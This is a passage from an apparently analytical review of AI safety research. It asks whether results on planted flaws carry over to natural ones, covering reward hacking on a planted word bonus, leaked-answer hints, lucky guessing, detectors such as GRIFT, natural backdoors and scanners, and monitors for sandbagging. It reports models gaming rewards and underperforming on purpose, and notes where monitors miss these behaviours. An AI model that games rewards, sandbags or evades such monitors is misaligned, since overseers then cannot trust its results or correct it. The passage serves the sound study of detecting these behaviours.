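| EvoPrompt | 53.44% (3) | 52.39% (1) | 59.49% (2) |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% (1) | 51.95% (2) | 52.10% (3) |

Reinforcement learning found the most real loopholes, but it came second on the synthetic set and third on the fictional one. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods, then

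ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which for four methods is 1 − Σd²/10. Between the historical and synthetic sets, the ranks differ by 2, 1, 2 and 1. The squares add up to 10, so the correlation is 0. Between the historical and fictional sets, the squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 0.4.

Four methods are far too few to draw a conclusion from these numbers. If the methods were ranked at random, 9 of the 24 possible orders would give a correlation of at least 0.4. Even identical rankings would not be significant at the usual 5% level, because a perfect match or reversal happens by chance one time in 12.

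Some of the ranks also depend on tiny margins. EvoPrompt beat reinforcement learning on the synthetic set by 0.44 points, and if those two had swapped places, the correlation with the historical set would have been 0.4 instead of 0. The historical scores are consistent with an answer key of ten loopholes per environment. If so, Best-of-N and EvoPrompt differ on the historical set by one loophole out of 320.

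The two planted sets contain the same loopholes but tell different stories, and their rankings of the methods have a correlation of −0.2. Changing only the story thus reordered the methods at least as much as replacing real loopholes with planted ones. The story also affected how often the model refused when the researchers asked it outright to find a loophole. It refused much more often in the synthetic environments than in the fictional ones. The low correlations with the historical set are therefore weak evidence that the origin of a loophole matters.

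When ranked by a different measure, the three methods came in the same order on the planted and historical sets. Liu and colleagues counted the distinct plans that matched nothing in the answer key, as a sign of new loopholes. Reinforcement learning had the highest share (12.8% on the historical set, 34.2% on the synthetic and 32.6% on the fictional), followed by IterPrompt and then EvoPrompt. The order would be the same on all three sets by chance one time in 36. The higher shares on the planted sets may mean that the invented rules contain loopholes that nobody planted, but a plan that matches nothing in the key may not exploit any loophole.

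### Other differences between the rule sets

Liu and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's lead on the historical set to the number of loopholes. Real regulations have several interacting loopholes, so a method gains by continuing to adapt after the system closes the first one. The planted environments concentrate on a single loophole, so a method has little left to gain once it has found it. If this explanation is right, an experimenter could reproduce the historical result by planting more loopholes in each environment.

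To support this explanation, the researchers report that recall levels off much earlier on the planted sets, but the difference in their figures is small. With reinforcement learning, the first five successful plans accounted for 97% of final recall on the fictional set and 93% on the historical one. With Best-of-N, the difference was reversed, with the first five accounting for 81% on the synthetic set and 85% on the historical one.

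Another possible explanation is that the model remembered the loopholes. The researchers collected the real ones from news reports, forums and policy documents, which the model may have read during pretraining. In an environment about drug patents, the model first found the loophole that a US law closed in 2003 during reinforcement learning, then the one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013, and then some that Congress has only discussed closing. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can go beyond existing reforms, but a model that had read about the reforms and proposals might produce the same sequence.

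The fictional set was used to rule out memories of real institutions, but its environments rewrite the synthetic rules. Rewriting the historical rules in the same way would have been more informative, because any remaining difference from the planted sets could not then come from recognising a famous loophole.

The historical loopholes are also not entirely natural, because a loophole works in the simulation only if the list of actions and consequences allows it, and the researchers had to construct that list for every regulation. The model that matched plans to known loopholes agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs, but all 100 came from the historical set. If it was more lenient or stricter with the invented worlds, the recall figures for the three sets are not comparable.

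Models trained only on the real, historical loopholes found more planted loopholes than models trained directly on the planted sets, and the best of them led by more than 15 points on both. Its recall was therefore at least 67%, above every score in the table. Reinforcement learning would thus have ranked first on all three sets if the researchers had trained it on the historical rules beforehand. The 15-point lead is somewhat overstated because it comes from the best of several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). The experiment also didn't test whether training on planted loopholes helps models find historical ones, which is what a developer who relies on planted loopholes needs to know.

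### One planted word and four unplanned habits

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering are more prone to reward hacking than models that answer directly. They trained both kinds from Llama-3.1-8B, using GRPO and the same reward model. To plant a flaw in the reward, they added 6.81 points (half a standard deviation) to the score of every answer that contained the word "absolutely". The table shows how many answers contained the word.

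| Training step | Model that answers directly | Model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The reasoning model exploited the bonus much sooner, although it used the word less often at the start. In other planted-reward testbeds, a higher starting frequency usually helps a policy discover a flaw, so something else must have led the reasoning model to exploit the bonus sooner.

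For the unplanned test, Bhaskar and colleagues measured four habits that people often associate with reward hacking in models trained without the bonus. One of them, engagement bait, is ending a response with an offer meant to keep the user talking. The table shows how much each habit increased during reinforcement learning.

| Habit | Model that answers directly | Model that reasons first |
|---|---|---|
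| Length | +166 words | +170 words |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.83 | +3.10 |
| Answers with engagement bait | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Answers with self-praise | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

The planted test suggests that reasoning makes a model hack sooner, while the unplanned habits show no consistent difference between the reasoning and direct models. But the researchers tracked the planted word, "absolutely", during training and measured the habits only before and after. Between those two points, "absolutely" rose about as much in both models, by 92 points in the direct model and 95 in the reasoning model. The reasoning model may also have picked up self-praise sooner, but two measurements can't show this.

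It is also unclear whether all four habits are hacking, since longer answers can be better. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, people preferred the reasoning model's answer to the direct model's 62% of the time. The increases in the second table therefore probably reflect both real improvement and exploitation, in unknown proportions.

The policies that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained took at least 460 steps to start exploiting a planted bonus for self-praise. In the runs by Bhaskar and colleagues, which had no planted bonus, self-praise became much more common within 120 steps. The models, prompts and rewards were all different, so this doesn't prove that policies exploit natural flaws sooner, but it suggests that the timing in one planted experiment is a poor guide to the timing in another pipeline.

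### Detectors tested on leaked answers and lucky guesses

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, compared detectors on two planted loopholes and a natural one. They planted hints that gave away the solution in the prompts for maths and programming problems. The maths hint, for example, was the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. The natural loophole was guessing on multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn the reward by picking the right option after faulty reasoning.

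Their own detector, Gradient Fingerprint (GRIFT), works on the reasoning that a model has written:

1. It calculates how training would change the model to make that reasoning more likely. To save time, it does this only for small matrices added to five of the model's layers.
2. It compresses the result into 1,024 numbers, the fingerprint.
3. It sorts the fingerprints of many answers into two clusters. A strong language model reads 16 typical answers from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacking.
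4. It scores each answer by its squared distance from the centre of the honest cluster (d₁) and the hacking cluster (d₂):

hacking score = e^(−d₂) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)).

An answer that is equally far from both centres scores 0.5, and one that is closer to the hacking cluster scores higher.

The researchers compared GRIFT with two existing detectors. One is a language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether it is genuine. The other, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points and checks how early the model being tested can give the right answer, since a model that has found a leaked answer doesn't need to finish working it out. The scores below are approximate F1 scores, which are high only if a detector finds most of the hacking and raises few false alarms. The maths scores are from early in training, before hacks made up nearly all the answers.

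| Detector | Maths (planted) | Code (planted) | Logic (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIFT | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| TRACE | At most 53 | 60 | 60 |
| Language-model monitor | At most 43 | 10 | 40 |

The detectors rank in the same order on all three tasks, so a developer using either planted test would have picked the detector that also worked best on guessing. The scores carried over less reliably. The monitor did about as well on logic as on maths but very badly on code, so its scores on the two planted loopholes differed more from each other than its maths score did from its score on the natural one. The monitor for code was a smaller model (32 billion parameters instead of 72 billion), which may explain part of the gap.

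A more serious problem is that "hacking" is defined differently for the logic questions. For the planted hints, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and labelled a response as hacking if its answer then became wrong. Lucky guesses can't be tested this way, so for logic they had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning was sound. A model that reasons carelessly but honestly and happens to reach the right option would be labelled as hacking. GRIFT's score on logic may therefore partly reflect its ability to detect poor reasoning.

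In their own checks, the two definitions often disagreed. In the code experiment, a judge model that wasn't told about the hints classified 94% to 100% of the typical answers from the honest cluster as honest, but swapping the hints confirmed only 55% to 59% of the answers in that cluster. The judge still identified the right cluster, which is all GRIFT requires, but its labels could be wrong for many individual answers.

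The researchers then used the detectors to reduce hacking. They stopped training before hacking took over, sampled new answers from the model and kept the correct ones. They filtered out likely hacks with a detector and fine-tuned the model on the rest. For maths and code, the table counts only answers that stay correct when the hint is wrong. For logic, it gives ordinary test accuracy, which also counts lucky guesses.

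| Training | Maths (planted) | Code (planted) | Logic (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| More reinforcement learning, no mitigation | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

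GRIFT again did best on all three tasks, but TRACE's result depends on which planted test is used. TRACE did better than random selection on maths and logic but slightly worse on code. A developer who had tested it only on code would have rejected a method that seems to help with guessing. These margins are small, however. TRACE's advantage on logic is about five of the 230 test questions, and its disadvantage on code is about one of 271.

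The planted maths hint reduced accuracy far more than guessing did on the logic task. Further training without mitigation cut accuracy by almost 25 points on maths but by 1.3 points (about three questions) on logic. This fits the theory about predictivity, since a leaked answer is always right and a guess is right only some of the time. But the logic experiment also used a different base model, and it had no version of the task without the loophole to show how well the model could have done.

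### Artefacts in medical images

Medical data allow planted and natural cues to sit in the same dataset. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, studied natural cues such as rulers and sticking plasters in photographs of skin lesions, tubes in images of the gut, and pacemakers in chest X-rays. They then planted a cue in one class of each dataset:

- a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, around melanomas
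- a timestamp on gut images that showed disease
- extra brightness in X-rays of enlarged hearts

They also planted a burst of noise in heart recordings (ECGs).

The team found all the cues but needed more than one tool, and whether a cue was planted or natural was a poor guide to which tool would work. Grouping the skin photographs by their heat maps revealed the planted circle, which is always in the same place, but not the rulers, whose position varies. The researchers found the rulers by grouping the photographs by the network's internal features instead.

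Planted cues were sometimes harder to find than natural ones. Several of the tools detect unusual behaviour, but the timestamp and the ECG noise did not clearly stand out as unusual because they dominated the network's decisions. The extra brightness was hard to recognise among the network's internal features, though other tools revealed it easily. A tool can therefore miss a planted cue because it is too strong and still find a weaker natural one.

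Pahde and colleagues also tested how well a network's internal activity could retrieve all the images with a given cue. A direction combining many neurons generally worked better than the best single neuron, for both planted and natural cues. The comparison slightly understates how well natural cues were retrieved, because their labels are incomplete. Some images that scored highly for a ruler or a pacemaker counted as errors even though they contained the object.

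The researchers knew the cues and had to recognise them in the results, so the test was not blind. The main mitigation results cover only the planted cues. To measure mitigation, the team added the cue to test images of every class, which is easy with a timestamp and much harder with a pacemaker. The side-by-side evidence therefore concerns detection and can't show whether the best mitigation for the planted cues would also be best for the natural ones.

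### Tools built for planted flaws

The clearest example of methods for planted flaws working poorly on natural ones comes from computer security. A backdoor is a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image, that makes a model give the answer an attacker wants. Attackers usually plant backdoors in the training data, but ordinary models can have similar weaknesses by accident, called natural backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined 56 ordinary models and found natural backdoors in all of them. The paper's own detectors found 315 in total, while existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

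If all 315 are genuine, the scanners found at most 21% of them. The true share could be lower, because the new detectors may have missed some, or higher, if they included weaknesses that shouldn't count as backdoors. But a fivefold difference is hard to explain by definitions alone. It arose even though most of the planted types of backdoor in the study had natural counterparts. Scanners can depend on details of planted triggers that natural ones lack. Size may be one such detail, since the natural triggers were often smaller.

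GRIFT's success still stands despite this result. It found leaked answers and lucky guesses about equally well. GRIFT separates answers by how the model produced them, without a description of any particular loophole, while the scanners targeted planted backdoors. GRIFT also led by about 20 points, so it stayed ahead when scores shifted between tasks. The scores of SocioHack's search methods were often much closer together, and their ranking changed even between two sets with the same planted loopholes. Averaging these studies would hide the differences that seem to determine whether a result carries over.

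Benchmarks that pool planted and natural flaws can also hide differences in how well a detector catches each kind. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents HackBench, a collection of records of AI agents doing research. Natural hacks were rare when the instructions forbade them, and came in only a few types, so the researchers inserted artificial ones into other records. The benchmark has 41 records with natural hacks and 128 with inserted ones. A detector that caught 90% of the inserted hacks but only half of the natural ones would still catch 80% overall.

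Reporting results for planted and natural flaws separately helps only if both involve similar behaviour. In a dataset from METR (2025), most of the natural examples are reward hacking, while the prompted ones show sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. This gap may reflect the type of behaviour rather than whether it was prompted, because a hack usually appears in the code, while sandbagging often leaves no trace in a model's output.
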